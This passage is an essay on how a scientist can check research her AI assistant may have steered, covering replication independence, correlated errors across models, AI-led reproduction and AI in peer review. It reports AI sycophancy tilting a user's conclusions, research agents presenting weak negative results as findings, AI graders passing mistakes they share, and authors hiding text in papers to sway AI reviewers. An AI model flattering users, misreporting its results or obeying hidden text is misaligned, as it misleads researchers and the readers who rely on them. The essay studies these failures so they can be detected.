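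Even a complete log is hard to interpret. She may have proposed the comparison herself in May because of an example the assistant gave her in March. The log would contain both messages, but a reader would have to guess whether one led to the other. Asking the assistant why it gave the example wouldn't settle this, since Mo warns that an AI's explanation may not reflect how it reached an answer.

An AI can try thousands of settings overnight, so people can't be relied on to write such records afterwards. Mo proposes "observable-by-default" workflows, in which research software keeps the records automatically. Somebody still has to read them, so she also proposes three levels of review. A computer would run routine checks on everything, people would inspect random samples and anything that looked unusual, and the most important claims would get a full human review. Work would also stop at set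 checkpoints until a person approved it. Mo calls these proposals starting points, and her paper doesn't test them.

If the assistant read thousands of doctors' notes to produce the epidemiologist's disease labels, a random sample would be a good way to check them. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Two doctors should read the sampled notes without seeing the labels. They should do this before she runs any analysis, because small errors can grow as they pass through a chain of AI steps, as Sipos, Andreozzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure*.

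A random sample of the log would almost certainly miss her choice of comparison group, because she made it only once and the log has thousands of entries. Decisions like this one need a full review, even if nothing about them looks unusual.

### Can she afford to check?

AI has made results much easier to produce than to verify, so this much checking may be unrealistic. Mo estimates that the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can check could grow by a factor of about 250 to 30,000 within five years. However, Mo assumes that people's capacity to check stays the same, and uses the length of the tasks an AI can complete to measure how much there is to check.

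Machines can sometimes make checking faster too. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to translate it into Lean and verify it, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes. Human scrutiny is much slower. The Clay Institute will consider awarding its prize only after a solution has appeared in an approved publication, withstood at least two years of scrutiny and gained broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem*. The objection is therefore strongest for work that no machine can check, which includes most of what the epidemiologist concluded about the drug.

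She doesn't have to check everything the assistant produced. If it suggested fifty possible side effects, she can leave most of them as unverified ideas and tell her readers so. But she has to check the main result before she publishes it as a finding, even if checking is expensive, because doctors may prescribe the drug based on it.

She can keep the cost down by starting with quick checks that could undermine the paper. If her records include injuries, comparing how often the drug's users and the comparison group broke a wrist might take her an afternoon. If the drug's users had far fewer breaks, she can wait until she has a better comparison group before paying a programmer to reproduce the main result.

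## When is a replication independent enough to count?

Even if the programmer reproduces the main result exactly, the epidemiologist's sample of patients may have been unusual, or the people who take the drug may have been healthier to begin with. To check for these problems, she needs a replication, which tests the claim again with new data or a different method.

Several replications can share one mistake, and then she learns little more from all of them than from the first. Before she counts successful replications, she should ask what could make them all wrong at once.

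### How often published findings pass

Besides reproducing or replicating a finding, a team can run a different analysis on the same data, which WesternU's news article *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* calls a test of robustness. Three studies published in Nature in April 2026 measured how often findings pass these three checks.

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* sampled 600 papers and found available data for only 24%. The team assessed 143 papers, including some whose data it had to rebuild from the original sources. It reproduced the published results precisely for about 54% of them, and at least approximately for about 74%. So even reproduction can't be taken for granted. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) tried different analyses, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant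 in the same direction.

Claims held up less often when they were tested on new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), teams tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. They found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 49% of the papers, and the typical effect was less than half as large as in the original studies.

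The papers in the reproduction and replication studies came out between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. About half of the findings failed to replicate, so research can go wrong quite often without an AI assistant. The rate may differ for drug studies, which these projects weren't designed to cover.

### What makes two checks independent

Scientists call a result robust if they keep getting it in different ways. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* reports a simple argument by the philosopher William Wimsatt for checking results this way. Suppose each of *n* checks has a probability *p* of misleading the epidemiologist, and the checks go wrong independently. The probability that all of them mislead her is then *p*<sup>n</sup>. With three checks that each go wrong one time in ten, it is one in a thousand.

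She can multiply like this only if the checks go wrong for separate reasons. If three colleagues analyse the same list of patients, and the assistant gave a tenth of those patients the wrong diagnosis, all three will use the wrong diagnoses, and repeating the analysis won't reduce that error.

Even people who disagree can share an error. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help a whole group. Almost all of them implied that group selection rarely matters, but in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles it was strong. He found five unrealistic assumptions that many of the models shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of the five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so their opinions can't explain the agreement.

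Schupbach thinks complete independence is too strict a requirement, because some of the best checks in science don't have it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed pollen grains moving about in water. He suspected the motion was peculiar to that plant's pollen, until he saw it in pollen from other plants. Then he saw it in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, so it couldn't come from any life in the grains. These experiments were alike in most respects, and a problem with the water or the lighting could have spoiled all of them. They were still worth doing, because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones hadn't.

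On Schupbach's account, a new check adds something if we would expect it to succeed if the claim is true and to fail if some remaining rival explanation is true. The epidemiologist could repeat her study with prescription records from another country, again comparing people who take the drug with people who take nothing. But if the drug's users there are also healthier to begin with, the replication will succeed even if the drug is useless. She would learn more about this problem by using her own records again and comparing the drug's users with people who take a different drug for the same condition, although that changes much less about the study.

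A claim and a rival explanation can both be true. The drug might work, and its users might also have been healthier to begin with. Schupbach still treats these as competitors, because if healthier users are enough to explain the scientist's result, the result no longer gives her a reason to think the drug works.

Schupbach's account may work less well when the checks are theoretical models, and *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines its limits in those cases. The epidemiologist's replications use real patients, so she can adopt Schupbach's test without settling that question.

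### The value of a second success

The epidemiologist's credence that the drug works fell to about 0.63, or odds of about 1.7 to 1, once she allowed for the chance that the assistant had steered her. Suppose that a replication will succeed with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. A success is then eight times as likely if the drug works, so it multiplies her odds by eight, to about 13.8 to 1, and raises her credence to about 0.93. A second independent success multiplies the odds by eight again and raises her credence to about 0.99.

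Suppose the second team borrowed the first team's cleaned data and code, and was therefore bound to get the same answer. Its success would be equally likely whether or not the drug works, so her confidence that the drug works should stay at 0.93. If she thinks there is an even chance that the second team did this, her confidence should rise to about 0.96.

The possibility of an error that affects every check limits how confident she can become. Say there is a 10% chance of a shared error that makes every replication succeed, even if the drug does nothing. Then a useless drug has at least a 10% chance of passing any number of replications. A drug that works has at most a 100% chance of passing them all, so no run of successes can multiply her odds that the drug works by more than 10. That would take her odds to about 17 to 1, a credence of just under 0.95.

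With her replications she won't even get that far, because a drug that works should still fail about one in five of them:

| Successes, with no failures | Her credence if the replications are independent | Her credence with a 10% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 3 | over 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.77 |

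Her credence that the drug works peaks after two successes and then falls. If the drug works and the replications are independent, ten successes in a row would happen only about 11% of the time, whereas the shared error would produce them every time. A longer perfect run therefore points more strongly to the error. The eight supportive studies the assistant showed her were suspicious for the same reason.

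If she could reduce the chance of a shared error from 10% to 1%, two successful replications would raise her confidence to about 0.98. No number of successes could raise it that high while the chance stayed at 10%. So after one or two replications, she should try to find and remove a shared cause of error rather than repeat the same study.

She also has to count the failures, as with repeated tests on held-out data. If the drug does nothing, five independent replications have a 41% chance of producing at least one success.

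### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Another AI is the easiest second opinion to get, but the evidence is discouraging on whether a model from a different company would notice if the scientist's own assistant had steered her.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

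Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. So if the epidemiologist picks the two best assistants she can find, she may get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

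Random guessing is a low standard, though, because some wrong answers are tempting. Two people who both got a question wrong would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. The study by Kim and colleagues doesn't show whether models share more errors than human experts do.

The problem hasn't gone away with newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

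If the epidemiologist polled fifteen assistants about her drug and only one disagreed, that one might be more useful to her than the other fourteen, provided she checked its reasons. She shouldn't simply believe it, because nobody can tell from the votes alone when the minority is right.

Shared errors also affect an AI that marks another AI's work. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, and the graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. When grader and model made the same mistake, the grader marked it as correct. (A peer reviewer who relies on a similar model could miss a flaw in the epidemiologist's paper in the same way.)

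She may also want a second AI to suggest explanations that she and the assistant never considered. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that, on creative tasks, different models' responses resemble each other much more than different people's do. This suggests she would get a wider range of ideas from five colleagues than from five assistants.

These tests all use set questions, so they don't show how often two assistants would make the same mistake about a drug. But they give her a reason not to treat agreement between two models as an independent success worth 8 to 1.

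### Can an AI do the checking?

An AI could carry out the whole check instead of just giving an opinion. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested this for reproduction in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce published social science results, find coding errors and propose further checks. Some worked without AI, some used ChatGPT for help, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight.

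Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, and teams with ChatGPT as a helper reproduced 91%. The AI-led teams reproduced 37% and took longer. Because the assignment was random, most of the AI-led failures were probably due to problems with the checking rather than the papers. If an AI working alone had failed to reproduce the epidemiologist's result, she would have had little reason to worry.

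The AI-assisted teams reproduced nearly as many results as the teams without AI but found significantly fewer major coding errors. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), a discussion paper on the same experiment, reports that AI-assisted teams found only 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led ones. A colleague who checks the epidemiologist's code with an assistant might confirm her numbers but miss a major error in the code. Brodeur and colleagues regard the AI-led result as a lower bound on what AI can do, and the versions of ChatGPT they used are now old.

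A replication requires more judgement than a reproduction, because somebody has to decide what counts as a fair test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to powerful computers, but couldn't see the papers. The original researchers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

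The agents did all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem they met. But the researchers rejected both of the resulting papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They presented these weak negative results as real findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called one such conclusion "a huge leap". An agent that replicated the epidemiologist's study in this way might test the drug on too few patients, find no effect and report that the drug doesn't work.

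Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with different supporting software and a model from a different company, GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed in nearly all the same ways, so changing the model again did little to remove the shared weakness. This is only one comparison, but it is closer to the epidemiologist's situation than multiple-choice questions are.

The agents' hypotheses also resembled the researchers' initial ones, which the agents hadn't seen. That is a sign of competence, but it also suggests that an agent might think of the same explanations as the epidemiologist and miss the same ones.

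The study included only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, so we can't tell from it how good such agents are. The researchers plan to repeat it with newer models. For now, I think the epidemiologist can use agents for much of the programming in a replication, as long as a person who knows the field chooses the comparison and the number of patients.

### What she should change

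She can't change everything at once, and she doesn't need to. She should list the errors that could have produced her result and choose changes that would expose them:

| What she changes | An error this could expose | An error that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| The data | A lucky sample, or faults in her records | Healthier users in both groups of patients |
| The method | A bad comparison group | Wrong diagnoses in the data |
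| The people | Choices that suited her hopes | An assumption that the whole field makes |
| The AI model | A quirk of her assistant | Mistakes that many models make |
| Who words the hypothesis | Answers that follow her hunch | Anything wrong with the data |

New data should come from patients whose records neither she nor the assistant has used. If the assistant labelled the diagnoses in her own study, doctors should make the diagnoses in the new one. She already has a good candidate for the method, which is to compare the drug's users with users of a different drug. If the drug still looks beneficial, the result is much less likely to be due to its users being healthier to begin with.

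The replicators should include someone experienced with this kind of data. In the economics and political science study, more experienced research teams found published results *less* robust, perhaps because they knew better where to look for problems. A student who repeats the scientist's steps under her supervision may notice mistakes she missed, but probably won't think of new ways the result could be wrong.

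At least one replication should use a method chosen without AI, since a different model may make the same errors as her assistant. This would take longer, but she needs it only for the main result.

A replication's independence depends partly on who words the hypothesis. If the scientist asks another team, or another assistant, to "confirm that the drug lowers the risk", she passes on the hunch that may have biased her own work. When Miao and colleagues stated a belief in their agents' instructions, the agents' reports leaned towards it. A third person could write the question instead, call the two medicines A and B, and ask how the risk of the disease differs between the people who take them. Nobody doing the analysis would then know which answer she hoped for.

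The rival who thinks the drug useless could be even more helpful than a neutral team. Suppose the rival does a new study with the same kind of assistant and different patients. There is again a 50% chance of steering, but this time towards finding no benefit. If the rival still finds a benefit, steering can't be the reason. With the same figures as before, that finding favours the drug by 9 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.1). It would raise the epidemiologist's credence from 0.63 to about 0.94, even though the rival's assistant was no more trustworthy than hers.

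This works only for errors that depend on what the user suspects. If the assistant gave them both the same faulty code for handling deaths, the rival's hunch would not correct it.

### If the replication fails

A failed replication is 4.5 times as likely if the drug doesn't work than if it does (0.9 divided by 0.2), so it should lower her credence that the drug works from 0.63 to about 0.28. It should also make her moderately more suspicious of the assistant. Among the 300 researchers in her position who concluded in favour of their drugs, 200 were steered. If everyone's result went through such a replication, 137 would fail, and 110 of those would belong to steered researchers, so a failure raises the chance that she was steered from 67% to 80%.

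A successful replication wouldn't rule out steering either. Of the 163 researchers whose replications would succeed, 90 were steered, so she could be 93% confident that the drug works and there would still be a 55% chance that the assistant had steered her. If it had, she would have been right by luck, and she would have no more reason than before to trust the other conclusions it helped her reach.

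A replication can also fail for ordinary reasons. It may be badly designed, miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original in a way that seemed unimportant. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used Barack Obama. Someone repeating it today has to choose between Obama and the current president, and may choose wrongly. Likewise, a drug might work at the dose doctors prescribe in one country but not at the lower dose they prescribe in another.

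The most likely problem is that the study is too small. The replication projects found that first estimates tend to be too high. Suppose the epidemiologist plans a replication with an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one she reported. If the real benefit is half that size, the chance drops to about 29%, and the study will probably fail even though the drug works. Such a failure should lower her credence only from 0.63 to about 0.58. She should plan for a benefit smaller than her own estimate, which requires many more patients.

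She should also write down beforehand what will count as a failure. The replication project tried thirteen ways of judging success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the method.

To learn whether the AI steered her, she would have to replicate several of her conclusions and compare the results. Sycophancy should have affected the conclusions she expected, and not those that surprised her, like the dizziness. Say she had ten of each kind, and seven of the surprising conclusions replicated but only three of the expected ones. That would be hard to explain as ordinary bad luck, since surprising findings are usually less reliable. If both kinds failed equally often, she should look first for a cause unrelated to her expectations, such as faulty records or studies that were too small.

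## What can outside reviewers see that she cannot?

A full set of replications could take years, and the epidemiologist has to decide what to do with her draft papers before then. She can ask other people to look at her evidence. The provider's message gives her a reason to doubt her own judgement but not theirs, even though they may not be better scientists than she is.

### Why the warning applies only to her

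Christensen makes this point with an example about drugged coffee. Suppose my friend and I both know the puzzle, and we both know that I drank the drugged coffee. Knowing this should make me much less confident of my answer, but it doesn't affect what my friend should believe about the puzzle, because nobody drugged her.

Most evidence counts the same way for everyone who considers it. If a new trial found no benefit, it would count against the drug for the epidemiologist and her colleagues alike. But the force of higher-order evidence often depends on who is doing the thinking. A colleague who has read the same trials could reasonably be 90% confident that the drug works while she should be 63% confident, even if they both know the same things.

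Christensen also discusses an example from Thomas Kelly, in which Alice draws a conclusion from some evidence and tells Ben, who has the same evidence. If Ben was inclined to disagree, her conclusion gives him some reason to think he misread the evidence, but Alice can't count it as a further reason to believe what she concluded. So a colleague's opinion can help the epidemiologist even if he has no new facts. Her opinion is worth less to him, since he knows about the provider's message too.

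The colleague doesn't share any damage the assistant did to her judgement, but gaps in her evidence can still mislead him. If the assistant was selective about which studies it showed her, he could reason well from her files and still reach the wrong conclusion. He therefore needs to check the patient records and code and do his own literature search, as well as consider her account.

He also mustn't have been steered in the same way. He can still have used AI, since someone who used her assistant only to study childhood asthma may have no bias about this drug. But a colleague who shared her hunch and explored it with the same assistant would be a poor choice, however able he is. About a third of the scientists in Nature's poll said they never use AI, so she should be able to find someone suitable.

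Finally, he should find out what she didn't do by asking which comparison groups she considered, what she typed when she searched for papers, and how many analyses she ran before the one in the draft. If she never thought of comparing the drug's users with people who take a different drug, he may learn more from discovering that than from checking every line of her code.

### Can she be trusted to choose them?

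An obvious objection is that the epidemiologist has to pick her reviewers using the judgement that is in doubt. Scientists often rate each other against their own opinions about the subject, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. If she did that, she would give the highest ratings to people who share her mistakes.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone can choose between rival experts when she has no opinions of her own to rely on. He considers judging them by their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records. He has laypeople such as jurors in mind, but the epidemiologist is in a similar position about this one drug.

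Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, an ordinary person couldn't check a prediction that there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. A person who keeps getting such predictions right is probably an expert. The epidemiologist could look for researchers who predicted in print what large trials of other drugs would find, and count how often they were right. A good record would be an independent reason to trust them.

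A reviewer's interests are also fairly easy to check. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. She should avoid reviewers who are paid by the drug's manufacturer or a competitor, or who are co-authors and would share the credit.

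Counting how many experts agree is riskier. A guru's followers all agree with him, but their agreement adds nothing to his word. Goldman uses probability theory to show that the same can be true of people who think for themselves some of the time. Let H be the claim that the drug works, X(H) the epidemiologist's belief in it and Y(H) a reviewer's belief in it. The reviewer's agreement adds support only if:

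P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) & not-H)

If she believes the drug works, a reviewer's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when it does than when it doesn't. A junior colleague who would agree with her 80% of the time in either case adds no evidence, even though he sometimes disagrees.

A reviewer can meet this condition by using separate evidence. He can also start from her reasons, think of objections she never considered, and agree only if he can answer them.

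She could also listen to two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other can't, that is some evidence that the first has more expertise, although Goldman warns that quick, polished answers can mislead. Such answers are probably even weaker evidence now that an AI assistant can supply a fluent reply to almost anything.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects Goldman's approach. These are good reasons not to choose a reviewer by credentials alone, but the epidemiologist can check a reviewer's findings herself. If a reviewer reports that her code drops 3,700 patients, she can look for them. She can also write down what she wants in a reviewer and let someone else choose.

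### Three kinds of outside review

The epidemiologist could submit her paper to a journal for peer review, run a joint study with the rival who thinks the drug useless, or pay people to find her mistakes. In her case they would probably have different strengths:

| Kind of review | What it would probably catch | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | A weakness that people in the field already look for | Faulty code, or analyses she left out of the paper |
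| Adversarial collaboration | Choices that favoured the drug | An assumption she shares with her rival |
| Paid error-hunting | Missing patients, wrong labels, misquoted studies | A question that nobody thought to ask |

Peer reviewers often see only the finished paper, and they can miss flaws even in that. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a paper. Medical reviewers may do better, but the epidemiologist shouldn't become much more confident just because her paper passes review.

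In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree work on a study together and try to agree beforehand on what would settle the question. For example, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth had published conflicting findings on whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data together and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people, so each had been partly right.

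The epidemiologist's rival has a strong motive to ask about the analyses she didn't run. He would probably insist on comparing the drug with another one, and she would insist on enough patients to detect a modest benefit. But they might both accept a faulty definition of the disease, especially if they got it from the same assistant.

Software companies pay outsiders to report security faults, and she could pay reviewers to find errors in her paper. This would give them a reason to keep looking after the paper starts to seem sound. But they will look for whatever earns a fee, so she should also pay for plausible explanations of her result that she hadn't considered. Someone else should decide which reports deserve payment, because she has an interest in rejecting the serious ones.

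### When the reviewer uses AI too

An outside reviewer may rely on an AI assistant too. The best figures come from machine learning conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a detector classed 21% of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference (15,899 of 75,800) as AI-generated. ICLR prohibits reviewers from generating reviews with AI, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

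ICML, another of these conferences, tested two policies in 2026. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly chose a tenth of the papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved them to the policy that banned language models.

The policy made almost no difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers reviewed under the ban and 26.5% of those reviewed under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

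This doesn't show that AI has no effect on reviewers, because many of them broke the rules, so the trial compared less AI use with more. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. In a sample of reviews, a detector classed only 52.2% as human-written for papers under the ban, and 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. The trial also didn't measure whether the reviews were correct, and reviewers could give the same average score while missing different flaws.

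An earlier analysis, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, and raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1%. ICML's experiment is better evidence of a policy's effect, because the organisers assigned the policy at random. But the ICLR analysis compared the reviews themselves, so a small effect of AI remains possible.

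Some ICML reviewers noticed that a model had influenced them. One said they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Of those who used a model, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. That is weak reassurance, since most people in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice that their opinions had shifted.

Authors can also try to get a better review by hiding text in a paper that an AI will read but a person won't see. ICML's organisers used hidden text to catch reviewers who gave papers to a language model despite the ban. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. The test flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who admitted breaking it. NeurIPS, a third large conference, tells its reviewers not to share submissions with "any unsanctioned LLMs", but such a rule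 is hard to enforce.

AI reviews can still be useful if everyone knows that an AI wrote them. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasise minor issues.

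Among the reviewers and organisers, 46.6% agreed that the AI found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and believing that a review found an error doesn't confirm the error. But they suggest that the epidemiologist should add an AI review to the human ones, not replace them.

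She would gain less from several AI reviewers than from several human ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* finds that AI reviewers tend to write similar reviews and lack human reviewers' range of perspectives.

AI could also help human reviewers write better reviews. In a trial at ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and blinded evaluators found the revised versions more informative. NeurIPS (2026) designed an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with more structured help. The most useful result for the epidemiologist would be how many known flaws each group catches.

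### How researchers decide what to trust

Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, asked 15 researchers to think aloud while using AI to explore the literature and develop research questions. All 15 relied on signs of credibility such as familiar authors, citation counts and respected journals. Eight repeatedly checked details by hand, and 11 found that their trust in AI was fragile and that they had to re-establish it by checking.

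Some of these habits would work badly for the epidemiologist. One participant judged an AI's output by comparing its plots with those from past projects. This works if the past projects are sound, but hers from the last eighteen months may have the same fault as the new output. Looking for familiar names is also a poor way to find out which papers are missing, because AI models already tend to recommend famous ones.

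Ten participants used AI only for tasks they considered low-stakes. For one of them, these included surveying the literature and "finding a research gap". But the gap determines what a scientist studies next, so an assistant could strongly influence a project while its user believed she had made the important decisions herself. A reviewer could discover this by asking where the research question came from.

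The study is small, and most participants were doctoral students. Many had learned to do research before AI tools were widely available, so they had something to compare the output with, which newer students may lack.

### Disclosure isn't enough

Many journals now ask authors to say how they used AI, but few papers disclose it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI, but only about 0.1% of the papers examined since 2023 disclosed using it. The disclosure rate had risen to only 0.43% by early 2025.

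Authors may have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In another study he cites, 402 members of the public trusted a scientist less, and expected less accurate work, when the scientist had delegated part of the research to a language model rather than a doctoral student. The participants weren't told how anyone had checked the model's output.

Even an honest disclosure may leave out what a reviewer needs to know. The epidemiologist could truthfully write that she used an assistant "to search the literature and write analysis code" without mentioning that the assistant suggested the comparison group, or that she stopped searching after eight supportive studies.

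Mirończuk distinguishes routine delegation, such as correcting grammar, from cognitive delegation, in which an AI's output becomes a basis for choosing or justifying something in the research. Asking for a list of papers is routine if she judges each one herself and also searches in other ways, but it becomes cognitive delegation if she lets the list determine which evidence counts.

He argues that responsible authors need what he calls authorial warrant, meaning that they can understand, justify and defend their claims without treating an AI's output as sufficient justification. One test is to question them live, without access to AI. He acknowledges that nobody has yet validated such tests.

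Live questioning would catch a scientist who can't explain her own analysis, but the epidemiologist might pass even if the assistant had steered her. She understands her method and can give good reasons for it, though she may have learned those reasons from the assistant. She also can't defend her paper against a rival explanation that neither of them raised. The reviewer should ask her for the best alternative to her conclusion, then compare her answer with someone else's.

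### What if everyone in the field uses the same assistant?

Outside review depends on finding someone who hasn't been steered in the same way. If every epidemiologist who studies this drug received the provider's message, they would all have the same reason for doubt, and no colleague in the field could read the evidence without that doubt.

A bias from training could be harder than sycophancy for outside reviewers to detect, since it might leave no disagreement to investigate. Goldman warns that when a bias affects a whole discipline, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much the experts' agreement is worth.

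One tool can already reach a large part of a field. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, a Google tool gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers, according to ICML (2026). The conference received 24,661 submissions. The feedback may well have improved many papers, but if the tool regularly misses one kind of mistake, thousands of authors could have received the same false reassurance.

Using a wider range of assistants would help only partly, because different models share many errors. A field could get a more independent check by having some research groups choose questions, search the literature and analyse data without AI, so that other groups could compare results with theirs. These groups would probably work more slowly, so someone would have to pay for them and make sure their members didn't lose out on jobs.

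ICML's experience suggests that telling people not to use AI isn't enough to produce an unaided group. The members would have to want to work without it, and might need computers that can't access an assistant. They would also need to avoid learning what the rest of the field expects to find, because an assistant can influence them through their colleagues' papers.

Older work is the easiest source to get that AI assistants can't have influenced. Reviews and methods papers written before these assistants existed may discuss problems that people have since stopped mentioning. They have their own biases, as the models of group selection did, but a current assistant didn't cause those.

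Older methods, such as randomised trials, can help too. When a drug is assigned at random, the people who take it won't tend to be healthier at the start than those who don't, even if every researcher in the field has overlooked that possibility.

The field could also compare track records. Before the results of each large trial come out, researchers who use AI and researchers who don't could each predict the findings in writing. If the unaided group were right more often over many trials, that would be a reason to distrust the field's current judgement, and people outside the field could count the results themselves.
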